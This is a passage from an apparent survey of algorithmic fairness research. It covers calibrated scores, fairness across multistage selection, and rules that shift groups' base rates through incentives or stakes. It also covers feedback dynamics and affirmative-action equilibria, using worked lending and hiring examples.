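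The lender in this example gains by checking people whose results could change its decision. Deferral that equalizes all four rates can instead select people for whom another review is less likely to change the decision. On the COMPAS data, it mostly postponed decisions about people with very high or very low scores. A bank with a limited budget for second reviews therefore has to choose between spending it to equalize the rates and spending it to prevent the most mistakes.

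### Calibrated scores and equal-error decisions

Splitting the process into a score and a decision also lets the bank apply each criterion to a different output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows exactly when decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups.

Suppose the decision-maker accepts everyone whose score is at least c. A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score if, in each group, the qualified share is at least c among the people accepted and below c among the people rejected. The rule that gives the bank a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups meets this condition. In A, 70% of accepted and 30% of rejected applicants are qualified. In B, the figures are 50% and 16%. The bank can use these shares as scores, so that everyone it means to accept from B gets 0.5 and everyone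 it means to reject gets 0.16. The scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 0.4 for both groups reproduces the decisions.

B's accepted applicants score only 0.5, so they would not meet a cut-off of 0.6. To meet it, the bank would need a rule whose true positive rate is at least 3.5 times its false positive rate, which may require better data. The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A lender that loses ten times as much from a default as from turning away a good applicant should use a cut-off of about 0.9, which is much harder to meet when the base rate is low.

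Reich and Vijaykumar removed the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated, with a cut-off of 0.54. For lending, they used a US census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills throughout 2016. They compared people with at most a high school education, 11% of whom missed a payment, with more educated people, 7% of whom did. They equalized only the true positive rates for these two groups, with a cut-off of about 0.9.

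| Score the lender receives | Qualified people who get loans (more / less educated) | Unqualified people who get loans (more / less educated) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all data | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, equal true positive rates | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, sensitive data left out | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.591 |

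Equal treatment of qualified applicants raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and more educated applicants lost some of their advantage. Also requiring calibration did not increase the loss further. Leaving out sensitive data, which many lenders do for the sake of fairness, was worse for the lender and for qualified people in both groups.

Besides leaving predictive values unequal, the method changes some people's scores at random, so the lender learns less about them than it could have from the original data. If the lender's exact cut-off is uncertain, the designer can keep all scores out of a range around it, so any cut-off in the range gives the same decisions. This makes the scores less accurate and the requirements harder to meet.

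### Fairness at every stage or only at the end

Small gaps can compound when a process has several stages. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) study two-stage hiring under *equal opportunity*, the half of separation that requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of success. If qualified members of one group are 20% more likely than those of another to get an interview, and 20% more likely to get the job once interviewed, they are 44% more likely to be hired overall.

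The damage can be greater if a later decision depends on who else is left. *Individual fairness* requires a rule to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Each step may be individually fair, yet two similar people can have very different chances of promotion if one of them is hired into a much stronger team. They show that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that whoever designs one stage must consider the other.

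One response is to require fairness at every stage. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls this *local fairness*, and uses *global fairness* for fairness in the final result only. Local fairness implies global fairness, because if each stage passes the same share of both groups, the same share of both groups reaches the end. But global fairness does not imply local fairness. A bank could interview 60% of group A and 30% of group B, then lend to half of the people it interviewed from A and all of those from B. It would lend to 30% of each group, but applicants from B would have had half the chance of an interview.

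Emelianov and colleagues define the *price of local fairness* as the best precision, or predictive value, that a selector can reach under global fairness divided by the best it can reach under local fairness. In two-stage selections built from three standard datasets, the price was as high as 1.6, meaning that the globally fair selection had 60% higher precision. But when only global fairness was required, first-stage pass rates differed between groups by as much as 60 percentage points.

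When the selector knew each person's group from the start, requiring fairness at every stage usually reduced the quality of the selection only slightly, but a selector that had to be fair only at the end tended to treat the groups very differently at the first stage. When it learned the groups later, requiring fairness at every stage reduced quality more, but a selection that had to be fair only at the end was already closer to being fair at each stage. These results come from a model in which the selector knows exactly how every feature relates to being qualified, which real employers do not.

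Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, appear to reach a different conclusion. They study an employer that has a fixed series of tests before an expensive final interview, and can change only the chance that people who pass or fail each test move on. They prove that requiring equal opportunity at every stage does not lower the best achievable precision. Under the best policy, nobody who fails a test moves on. If qualified members of one group are more likely to pass, only some of that group's passers move on. For example, if every qualified person in A passes a test but only 80% of those in B do, the employer advances 80% of A's passers and all of B's.

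The two findings differ largely because Emelianov and colleagues fix the number of people selected at the end, so selecting fewer qualified people lowers precision. The employer in Blum and colleagues' model can interview fewer people and start with more applicants. Requiring equal opportunity at every stage does not lower that employer's precision, but it may lead the employer to turn away more qualified people.

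In an example from Blum and colleagues, an employer has two tests. The first passes three quarters of qualified people from A and no unqualified ones, but for B it is a coin toss. The second is equally accurate for B and a coin toss for A. The employer can use the first test only for A and the second only for B. Three quarters of the qualified people in each group then reach the interview, and nobody unqualified does, so separation holds at the end and precision is perfect. If the employer has to give qualified people equal chances at each stage, it must also hold a lottery at each stage for the group that the test cannot sort. It can keep perfect precision, but only 9/16 of qualified people (3/4 × 3/4) get through.

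Requiring full separation at every stage makes both tests useless. For B, the first test can only pass qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Separation then requires the same for A, so the employer has to ignore a test that works for A. The same happens with the second test, with the groups swapped. Blum and colleagues show that an employer who may not use group membership at all may also have to ignore a useful test. If a test passes every qualified person in one group but only half of those in the other, and nobody unqualified, the only group-blind way to satisfy equal opportunity is to skip the test.

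### When someone else makes the final decision

All of these designs assume that one decision-maker controls the whole process or at least knows how the later stages will work, which is often not the case. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, model a college that admits students by an entrance exam and an employer that hires from among its graduates. Each student has a *type*, a number that measures their value to an employer, and the average or the spread of types differs between two groups. The exam score and the college grade each equal the type plus random noise. The employer knows all this except each student's type, and hires a graduate if their expected type, given their group, grade and admission, is at least the cost C of hiring them.

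The college wants students of the same type to have the same chance of being admitted and then hired, whatever their group. It also wants the employer to have no reason to consider a graduate's group. Using the same exam cut-off for everyone achieves neither goal. Because grades are noisy, the employer relies partly on what it knows about each group. If the college admitted everyone, and the noise in grades had the same variance as students' types, the employer's best estimate would be halfway between a student's grade and the average for the student's group. Of two students with the same grade, the employer would rate the one from the group with the lower average as worse. Selecting students by exam reduces this difference but does not remove it, so the employer requires a higher grade from students in that group.

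The college can meet both goals if the exam measures type without error. It then admits only students worth at least C, and the employer hires them all. The college can also meet both goals by giving no grades and setting a very high exam cut-off for everyone. The employer again hires every graduate, so a student's chance of getting a job equals their chance of passing the exam. Kannan and colleagues note that several top business schools keep grades from employers, but a less selective college couldn't rely on this approach.

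If the college gives informative grades and employers have a range of hiring costs, neither goal can be met, even alone, unless the college admits nobody. For group to be irrelevant to employers at every cost in the range, students with the same grade must have the same expected type in both groups, over a whole range of grades. Kannan and colleagues show that this can happen only if the types of admitted students have the same distribution in both groups. Exam cut-offs cannot achieve that, because nearly every student of very high type is admitted whatever the cut-off, so the original difference between the groups remains among those students. If there is only one employer and the college knows its hiring cost, the college can at least make group irrelevant by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

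This result is harsher than the usual impossibility theorem. In a single decision, the bank can always meet separation or sufficiency if it gives up the other. Here, the college may be unable to meet either of two related goals because it doesn't control the last stage.

Fairness in an early stage may not last when someone else decides later. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) found that a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women does not necessarily lead to more diverse hires, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. The more closely the algorithm's criteria match the manager's, the less diverse the final hires are. A likely reason is that a manager who looks for the same things as the algorithm will tend to rank lowest the people it added to balance the list.

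In Kannan and colleagues' model, the college sorts students but doesn't improve their abilities. The model takes the two groups' types as given when students apply. Kannan and colleagues note that correcting for the unequal schooling behind the difference between the groups would require a model in which colleges can change students' types.

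## The case for decisions that change how qualified each group becomes

A bank learns more about its applicants from extra stages, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B are still able to repay. A bank can also influence those percentages. If it announces that it looks at savings, some people will save more, and some of them will become better able to repay. Somerstep and colleagues argue that decision-makers should use this influence to make the groups' base rates equal, because demographic parity, separation and sufficiency can then all hold. They contrast this with most earlier proposals, which leave the base rates unequal and either weaken a criterion or meet the criteria at different times.

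### How people respond to a decision rule

In the main model, a person's features, such as savings and income, form a list of numbers x. The log-odds that the person is qualified are the weighted sum β·x, so the probability that they are qualified is σ(β·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log-odds into a probability. The decision-maker chooses weights θ, which may differ between groups, gives each person the score θ·x, and accepts them with probability σ(θ·x).

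People know the weights and can improve some of their features. Raising the improvable features by amounts a costs a member of group g

(c_g/2) × (sum of the squares of a)

where c_g may be higher in one group, for example because its members live further from a college. Each person picks the improvements that raise their score the most after subtracting this cost. For each improvable feature, the best choice is

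a = θ_g/c_g

so people improve a feature more if the rule gives it more weight, and less if improvement costs them more.

These improvements can change whether people are qualified. Someone who raises a feature with a positive weight in β becomes more likely to repay, while someone who raises a feature with zero weight in β gets a better score without becoming more likely to repay. The decision-maker aims to predict accurately but is penalized for using large weights, since it could otherwise push up everyone's features without limit.

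One simplification is that people care about their score rather than their chance of acceptance. Someone almost certain to get a loan works as hard for a higher score as someone on the borderline, so everyone in a group improves by the same amount.

### What has to be equal afterwards

Let Y′ be a person's qualification after the response and D′ the decision about them. Somerstep and colleagues define two goals. *Equality of responses* means that the base rate, P(Y′ = 1), is the same in each group. *Equality of treatment* means that demographic parity, separation and sufficiency all hold for Y′ and D′.

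They prove that a rule meets both goals exactly when the pair (Y′, D′) has the same joint distribution in each group. In terms of the bank's original table, each of the four cells must contain the same share of A as of B. This follows because a group's base rate and its two error rates determine its whole table. Because the four shares add up to one, the rule must equalize three numbers: the share of people who are qualified, the share who are accepted, and the share who are both.

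Equality of treatment means equal rates, not the same rule for everyone. It implies equality of responses, because demographic parity and sufficiency can't both hold when base rates differ. Equality of responses doesn't imply equality of treatment, because a rule can violate the criteria even when base rates are equal.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Whether a rule can meet both goals depends on how many things the decision-maker can adjust. Somerstep and colleagues first consider the hiring firm described earlier, which assesses a single skill. A worker's skill determines their chance of being productive, and the firm hires workers who score above a threshold. The firm may set a different threshold for each group, but the wage and the reliability of the assessment are the same for both. Group A has an advantage because its workers either start with more skill or can improve more easily.

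No choice of thresholds makes the groups equally productive and gives them equal error rates. Because the assessment is equally reliable for both groups, the share of productive workers above a threshold depends only on the threshold. Equal true positive rates therefore require the same threshold for both groups. But with the same threshold, workers who start ahead stay ahead, and workers who can improve more easily improve more, so A ends up with the higher base rate. The proof assumes that improvement is hard enough that each worker has a single best response.

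The firm has to equalize three numbers across the groups, but it can adjust only each group's threshold. To give B's workers a stronger reason to improve, it would have to set a different threshold for B, which would give B different error rates. Somerstep and colleagues find the same obstacle in an older labour-market model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, where the only thresholds that meet both goals leave nobody qualified.

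A decision-maker that uses many features can adjust the weight of each one. Somerstep and colleagues prove that in their main model there are then many pairs of rules, one for each group, that meet both goals. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Features follow normal distributions, with the same spread in both groups.
- Improvement costs are quadratic, as in the formula above.
- Each kind of effort improves one feature, and some features cannot be improved.
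- The groups differ in only one way, either in their average features or in their cost of improvement.

Features that nobody can improve are useful because the decision-maker can adjust the error rates by changing the weights on them, without changing anyone's behaviour. More rules meet both goals when there are more features, and there may be none if there are too few. Somerstep and colleagues expect the result to hold beyond their assumptions, which they made mainly to simplify the mathematics.

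### A worked example

Suppose a lender looks at four features:

| Feature | Can people improve it? | Does it affect repayment? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | yes | yes |
| A certificate from a finance course | yes | no |
| Length of credit history | no | yes |
| Years at current address | no | no |

Each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the features are independent of one another. The two features that matter count equally, so β = (1, 0, 1, 0). Before anyone responds, half of each group is qualified. The cost of improvement, c, is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

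If the lender gives all four features a weight of 1 in both groups, people in A raise their savings and certificates by 1 each, while people in B raise them by 0.5 each. A's base rate rises to about 68%, but B's to only 59%. The lender can close this gap by judging B on savings alone, with weights (2, 0, 0, 0). People in B then raise their savings by 2/2 = 1, the same as people in A.

| After people respond | A, weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | B, weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | B, weights (2, 0, 0, 0) |
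|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Accepted | 78% | 65% | 78% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 73% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 65% | 52% | 65% |
| Predictive value | 73% | 67% | 73% |

The first and last columns match because the scores and log-odds have the same joint distribution in both groups. The average log-odds is 1 in each group. The average score is 1 + 1 = 2 in A and 2 × 1 = 2 in B. The variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 in A and 2² = 4 in B, and its covariance with the log-odds is 2 in both. Because the distributions are normal, these numbers determine the rest of the joint distribution.

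The groups start out identical, so with the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) for both, all the criteria hold on the day the lender announces the rule, and a one-shot audit that day would find nothing wrong. The gaps in the table appear only as people respond to the rule.

The rule is not accurate, even though its rates are equal across groups. It accepts 65% of unqualified people in each group, partly because it accepts each person with a probability that depends on their score. Even a coin toss would meet every criterion in this example, since nobody would improve and half of each group would be qualified. The advantage of the weighted rules is that they raise both groups' base rates to 68%.

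### What the rules ask of each group

People in A raise their scores partly by getting certificates, which take up half of their effort cost but do nothing for their ability to repay. Some such waste is unavoidable if the lender matches the groups as it does here. In the model, the cost of a person's effort is always half the resulting rise in their score. Because the groups' average scores are equal at the start and must be equal at the end, the effort cost is the same in both groups, 1 in the example. But improving takes less effort in A, so the same effort cost produces more improvement there. If people in A put all of it into savings, their savings would rise by about 1.4, compared with 1 in B, and A would have the higher base rate. To prevent that, the lender has to lead them to put at least half of it into something that doesn't improve their ability to repay.

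The rules also treat similar individuals differently. After the response, an applicant whose credit history is two standard deviations shorter than average, and who is otherwise typical of their group, has a 27% chance of being qualified in either group. The lender accepts this applicant with probability 50% in A and 88% in B, because the rule for B ignores credit history. An applicant with an unusually long history would have a better chance of acceptance in A.

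The groups in this example start out equal, but in the same model the lender's decisions can also close an initial gap. Suppose only savings and credit history matter, improvement costs c = 1 in both groups, and A's credit histories are one unit longer on average. Before anyone responds, about 68% of A and 50% of B are qualified. The lender could judge A only on credit history and B only on savings, each with a weight of 1. People in A then have no reason to change anything, while people in B raise their savings by 1. As a result, 68% of each group is qualified, the lender accepts about 70% of each, and all the criteria hold. No effort is wasted this time, but only people in B have to make any.

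Somerstep and colleagues present their approach as a way to remedy past injustice without discriminating against the advantaged group, and they note that unequal treatment is illegal in some fields. Their rules avoid discrimination in the sense that both groups end up with the same rates. In both examples, though, the lender has to know each applicant's group and use a different formula for each group.

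### One rule, kept in place

The figures in these examples describe where each group ends up if the lender keeps the same pair of rules. Somerstep and colleagues analyze only this steady state, not the path to it. So although people respond over time, a single fixed policy meets the criteria.

Somerstep and colleagues warn that if a lender steers the groups to equal base rates and then switches to one rule for everyone, the second policy may undo the work of the first. Suppose the lender in the four-feature example waits until 68% of each group is qualified and then uses (1, 1, 1, 1) for both. New applicants in B then have less reason to save, so B's base rate falls back to 59% and the gaps in error rates return. The lender would have to steer again, and could end up in a cycle that achieves neither goal.

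This happens because improvement always costs more in group B. By contrast, *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a hiring constraint that can eventually end, because a group's better record makes investing in skills cheaper for its later members.

### Finding the rules from data

A real decision-maker would not know the exact distribution of people's features. Somerstep and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a sample of people as they are now, together with a correct model of how people respond. It works in rounds:

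1. For any candidate pair of rules, use the response model to calculate how each person in the sample would change.
2. From the changed features, estimate how many people in each group would be qualified, accepted, or both, and how many errors the rules would make.
3. Set a price on each difference between the groups, and find the pair of rules with the lowest total of errors, prices and the penalty for large weights.
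4. If the groups still differ, raise the prices on the remaining differences and repeat.

The algorithm stops when changing either the rules or the prices would improve the result by less than a small tolerance. Apart from terms that depend on this tolerance and on the highest price allowed, the remaining gaps shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller group's sample size, so halving them takes about four times as many people from that group. The guarantee covers a decision-maker who chooses at random among the rules from different rounds, but the tests used a single rule. It also assumes that the decision-maker can solve the third step, which is hard in general. Somerstep and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

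The algorithm was tested on a simulated labour market with ten equally important skills. Workers in group A started with an average of 0.5 in each skill and those in group B with 0.1, and improvement cost 4 in A and 10 in B. The groups therefore differed in both starting skill and cost of improvement, which the proof treats separately. Roughly nine in ten workers in A and six in ten in B would be productive before anyone responded. The algorithm chose its rules using 500 workers, and the rules were then tested on another 500.

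On the first 500, the groups ended up almost exactly equal by every criterion. On the other 500, small samples and noisy measurements left some gaps, but Somerstep and colleagues report that separation, sufficiency, demographic parity and equal productivity all came close to holding at once. They compared the result with rules that each enforced one criterion on the population before it responded. The test shows that suitable rules can exist when both disadvantages are present and that the algorithm can find them. But the simulated workers responded exactly as the algorithm assumed they would, so the test is not evidence of how real workers would behave.

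### Changing what a decision is worth

A decision-maker with a single threshold can also change the reward. The hiring firm could not make the groups equal while it paid both the same wage, but it might if it could pay B's workers more. Penn and Patty (2026) develop this idea in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. They call the value of a favourable decision relative to an unfavourable one the *stakes*. Institutions often adjust stakes, for example by changing fines, sentences or benefits, and a bank could change its interest rate.

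In their model, each person chooses whether to become qualified, at a private cost c. Some people have a negative cost, which means they would choose to be qualified anyway. The decision-maker sees a noisy signal of each person's choice and makes a decision that is worth r_g to members of group g if it is favourable. Being qualified raises a person's chance of that decision from FPR to TPR, so people become qualified if

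c ≤ r_g × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand side is the incentive that the rule gives. If H_g(t) is the share of group g whose cost is at most t, the group's base rate is

p_g = H_g(r_g × (TPR − FPR))

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier model in which the stakes cannot be adjusted. A court decides whom to punish on the basis of noisy evidence, and people decide whether to commit crimes. The difference between a guilty and an innocent person's chance of punishment is what deters crime. If the evidence is equally reliable for both groups, the same threshold maximizes this difference in both, so the rule that minimizes crime also satisfies separation. If the court treated the evidence differently according to each group's crime rate, it would punish people partly for something they do not control, which would weaken the deterrent. But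 the groups have different opportunities for legal work, so their crime rates and predictive values generally still differ.

Penn and Patty prove that a decision-maker who can also set each group's stakes can always meet separation and sufficiency together, even if the signal is less reliable for one group.

The first step equalizes the error rates by making some decisions at random. Suppose a test gives a high result to 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in group A, but to 60% and 40% in group B. In Penn and Patty's construction, the decision-maker accepts 72% of the people in group A with high results and 44% of those with low results. In group B, it accepts everyone with a high result and 17% of those with low results. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 50%.

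In the second step, the decision-maker can set the stakes at zero for the group with the higher base rate, so that its members behave as they would have anyway, and raise them for the other group until the base rates match. The predictive values are then equal too. For each group, the decision-maker has set three numbers (two acceptance probabilities and the stakes) to equalize the three quantities that have to match.

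The first step reduces the gap between the true and false positive rates in A from 60 percentage points to 17, so a reward must be 3.6 times as large to give the same incentive. Penn and Patty chose this construction because it is easy to analyse, and they do not recommend it for practical use.

### Limits on the use of stakes

Penn and Patty propose two limits on what a decision-maker may do with stakes. *Equal stakes* means that the same decision is worth the same amount in both groups. *Aligned incentives* means that the rule does not lower any group's base rate below what it would be with no incentive.

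In three examples, costs follow normal distributions. Group A starts with more qualified people, and the incentive is r × (TPR − FPR).

| Costs in A (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in B (mean, standard deviation) | Incentive | Qualified before (A / B) | Qualified after (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 for A, 1 for B | 50% / 16% | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 for both | 50% / 16% | 84% |
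| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | −2 for both | 84% / 50% | 16% |

In the first example, B's costs are higher than A's across the whole distribution. At any given incentive, fewer people in B become qualified, so equal stakes always leave the base rates unequal. Penn and Patty prove that this holds whenever one group's costs are higher in this sense, so either the stakes differ or one of the two statistical criteria fails.

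In the second example, B starts behind, but many people in A have high costs, so B catches up when the incentive is strong enough. Separation, sufficiency, equal stakes and aligned incentives can all hold. Penn and Patty show that this is possible whenever the two groups have the same share of people with costs below some level of zero or more. Small changes in people's costs usually do not rule this out.

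In the second example, however, the criteria are compatible only when the incentive is exactly 2. At an incentive of 1, 69% of A and 50% of B become qualified, while at an incentive of 3, 93% of A and 98% of B do. A decision-maker that wants equal stakes therefore cannot choose how large they are.

If the same decision must have the same value for everyone, the third example can meet the statistical criteria only by rewarding people for being unqualified, which lowers the qualified share of both groups to 16%. With unequal stakes, an incentive of 0 for A and 2 for B would make 84% of each group qualified.

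The requirement of aligned incentives rules out that outcome, but the most accurate rule may not meet it. In *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, Penn (2025) proves that when a rule affects behaviour, the most accurate rule sometimes gives the favourable decision to the people who are less likely to have behaved well. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty (2025) describe accuracy-maximizing rules that encourage good behaviour in some groups and discourage it in others. They use "aligned incentives" to mean that the groups have similar incentives, whereas the later definition requires only that neither group be discouraged. The first example in the table meets only the later definition, because the rule gives B a strong incentive and A none.

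### What unequal stakes give up

In Penn and Patty's model, a decision-maker can remove unequal errors and unequal predictive values, but may have to make the same decision worth more to one group than to the other. Penn and Patty therefore do not claim to have removed the conflict between fairness criteria. They compare these unequal stakes with means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. Those policies depend on a person's own income, but the stakes in the model depend on group membership, so a well-off member of B would get B's stakes.

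Unequal stakes also undermine one reason for wanting separation. Patty and Penn (*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, 2023) call a rule *envy-free* if nobody about to be judged would rather belong to the other group. They prove that, when people's preferences do not depend on their group, an envy-free rule in a yes-or-no problem like the bank's must satisfy separation. On this view, separation matters because it gives people in both groups the same reasons to behave well.

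When the stakes are unequal, a rule can meet separation without being envy-free. Suppose two people in the first example, one in A and one in B, each have a cost of 0.5 to become qualified. Both face the same error rates, so the rule meets separation. The person in B becomes qualified because the incentive is 1, while the person in A does not because the incentive is 0. If an unfavourable decision is equally bad for both, the person in A would rather be in B, so the rule is not envy-free. In the second example, where the stakes are equal, the rule is envy-free.

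Penn and Patty's approach is closer to that of Somerstep and colleagues than they suggest when they describe the latter as relying on the population to change until the groups no longer differ. Both models offset a lasting disadvantage with lasting differences in treatment. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, it stays permanently harder for people in B to improve, so the lender has to keep weighing the two groups' features differently. In Penn and Patty's model, the groups differ in what the decision is worth to them.

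Both also need people to be able to change the trait that the decision is about. Penn and Patty point out that much of the research on how people react to algorithms assumes that people change only what the algorithm sees, as when an applicant moves money between accounts to look wealthier. The base rates then stay the same, so the fairness criteria still conflict. They suggest that their model suits tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate a decision and act on it. It does not suit medical diagnoses or past criminal records, which incentives cannot change.

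## The case for planning repeated decisions toward a fair long-run state

Somerstep and colleagues look for a fixed pair of rules whose steady state is fair. Other researchers judge the whole process, in which each decision changes the people the next one is about. On this view, a bank that meets separation every year is still unfair if its refusals steadily make group B less able to repay, and a bank that breaks separation for a few years may be fair if it brings both groups to a state where all the criteria hold.

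Judging whether a process is fair requires choosing a period to look at. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a firm that has seen three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from group A and two from group B. The hiring rates differ by a third, but after six candidates it is too early to expect parity. If an auditor fixes the number of decisions in advance, the firm can satisfy demographic parity up to that number and discriminate afterwards. Many researchers therefore look at the state the process eventually settles into.

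The usual mathematical tool is a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

- The *state* describes a person or population at one moment, for example by a credit score.
- The *decision* is what the institution does, such as granting a loan.
- The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state. It depends only on the present state and the decision, which is what "Markov" means.
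- The *long-run objective* adds up the results of all rounds, usually giving later rounds less weight.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a decision, or a probability of each decision, to every state. A bank that plans over repeated decisions may make a loan that loses money on average this year, because the loan improves the applicant's chance of repaying later loans.

### How feedback can shut a group out

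The simplest model fixes the policy and follows the transitions. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, consider an institution that gives a fixed number of places each round to the people with the highest scores. They define the qualified people as exactly those top scorers, and the institution sees every score, so it never makes a mistake. Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution with average μ, which means that the share of the group above a cut-off θ is exp(−θ/μ). After each round the group's average changes:

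μ_next = (1 − α) × μ + β × (share of the group accepted)

The group loses a fraction α of its average as households spend what they have, and gains β times the share of its members whom the institution accepted. In Paaßen and colleagues' example, group A has 200 people, group B has 100, there are 50 places, α is 0.5 and β is 5.

Suppose the average score starts at 1.5 in B and 2.0 in A. With a cut-off of about 3.28, the institution fills the 50 places by taking 11.2% of B and 19.4% of A. B's next average is 0.5 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.112 = 1.31, and A's is 0.5 × 2.0 + 5 × 0.194 = 1.97. The table continues the calculation and compares it with demographic parity, under which the institution takes the top 16.7% of each group.

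| Round | Top 50 scores: average in B / A | Top 50 scores: accepted from B / A | Parity: average in B / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 / 2.00 | 11.2% / 19.4% | 1.50 / 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 / 1.97 | 9.2% / 20.4% | 1.58 / 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.11 / 2.01 | 6.4% / 21.8% | 1.63 / 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.88 / 2.09 | 3.2% / 23.4% | 1.65 / 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.60 / 2.22 | 0.6% / 24.7% | 1.66 / 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.33 / 2.34 | 0.0% / 25.0% | 1.66 / 1.68 |

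With these numbers, a group's average stays level only if the institution accepts a share equal to a tenth of that average. B needs 15% in the first round but gets 11.2%, so its average falls and it gets even less in the next round. If A starts with any lead, it eventually holds every place.

Separation and sufficiency both hold throughout B's decline because the institution makes no errors, which is the perfect-prediction exception to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The institution also uses the same cut-off for everyone and ignores group membership. Of the usual criteria, only demographic parity fails, and meeting the others does not prevent B's decline.

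Under parity, both groups gain the same amount each round, and the gap between their averages halves. Both averages approach 5/3. The top 16.7% of each group are then also the top 50 people overall, and the institution again makes no errors, so all the criteria hold at once. Before that, parity reduces accuracy somewhat. Five or six of the 50 places go to people outside the top 50 in the first round, about three in the second, and one or two in the third.

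The result rests on strong assumptions. The model has a fixed number of places and counts people as qualified if they rank above others. This suits a university better than a bank, because one applicant's ability to repay does not depend on how many others can. The model also assumes that accepting someone helps their group whether or not that person is qualified, so a loan that is not repaid helps the group as much as one that is. Finally, it assumes that the two groups gain and lose at the same rates. If β were 4 for B and 5 for A, parity would hold B's average at 1.33 and A's at 1.67, and the errors would never stop. Paaßen and colleagues extend the analysis to other distributions, but say the model is not necessarily realistic and is meant to show that such situations can exist.

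The institution also cannot drop parity once the groups are nearly equal. Without parity, exactly equal averages would stay equal, but any small gap would grow. If the institution went back to selecting the top 50 scores in round 4, when the averages are 1.65 and 1.71, the gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.09 in one round, and B would again lose its places.

### Whether a temporary measure is enough

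Economists had already asked whether affirmative action could end once it had worked. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model an employer who assigns workers to an ordinary job or a better one. Only workers who have acquired a skill do well in the better job. The employer sees each worker's test result and group, but not whether the worker has the skill. The cost of acquiring the skill varies among workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups.

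The following figures lie within the range of their main example. Skilled workers pass the test 70% of the time, unskilled workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer gains 2 by giving the better job to a skilled worker and loses 3 by giving it to an unskilled one, so a worker with an unclear result gets the job only if they are at least 60% likely to be skilled. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers.

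If the employer expects 56% of group A to have the skill, a worker from A with an unclear result has a 66% chance of having it, which is high enough for the employer to give them the better job. A worker in A is then certain to get the better job with the skill and has a 20% chance without it. The skill is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56% of A acquire it. If the employer expects only 49% of group B to have the skill, a worker from B with an unclear result has a 59% chance of having it, and the employer turns them down. For B the skill is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% acquire it. Both expectations turn out to be correct, although the groups started out identical.

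Now suppose the law requires the employer to give the better job to the same share of each group, and B makes up 5% of the workforce. At the start, 65% of A and 34% of B have the better job. The cheapest way to comply is to keep the standard for A unchanged and promote everyone in B with an unclear result, plus some who failed. But workers who may be promoted even if they fail have less reason to acquire the skill. B's skilled share settles at 44%, lower than before the quota, and the employer promotes 21% of the people in B who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the law lapses, the employer returns to the old standard and B's share of the better jobs falls back to about a third.

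They also prove that a temporary quota works if raising the standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the better job, even after workers have adjusted how many of them acquire the skill. Roughly, this is the case when the test reveals little about skill, or when the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even under the strongest incentives. Under the quota, the employer must then come to have the same expectations of both groups, and lifting the quota changes nothing. Those expectations may still be low, because the quota can lower the employer's opinion of A instead of raising that of B.

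Coate and Loury think it is generally safer to pay B's workers a bonus for reaching the better job. The bonus makes the skill more valuable at any standard, so more workers acquire it, and the employer then relaxes the standard because more of B's workers are skilled. A small bonus helps only while it lasts, but a large enough one removes the bad equilibrium, and the government can then phase it out. Paying employers to promote B's workers can backfire in the same way as a quota. If employers give B none of the better jobs, though, a bonus cannot motivate B's workers because they have no chance of earning it, and a quota may be the only way to start.

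The evidence is weaker for the patronizing outcome than for the good one, in which affirmative action removes the stereotype. When Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the model in a laboratory, their results reproduced most features of the good equilibrium but departed from the predicted patronizing one.

Hu and Chen are more optimistic about temporary measures. In their model, workers enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire the same share of each group, and later move to a permanent one, where firms hire freely based on each worker's record. Natural ability has the same distribution in both groups, but education costs more for members of a group with a worse *reputation*, which depends on the share of its members who have recently done well at work.

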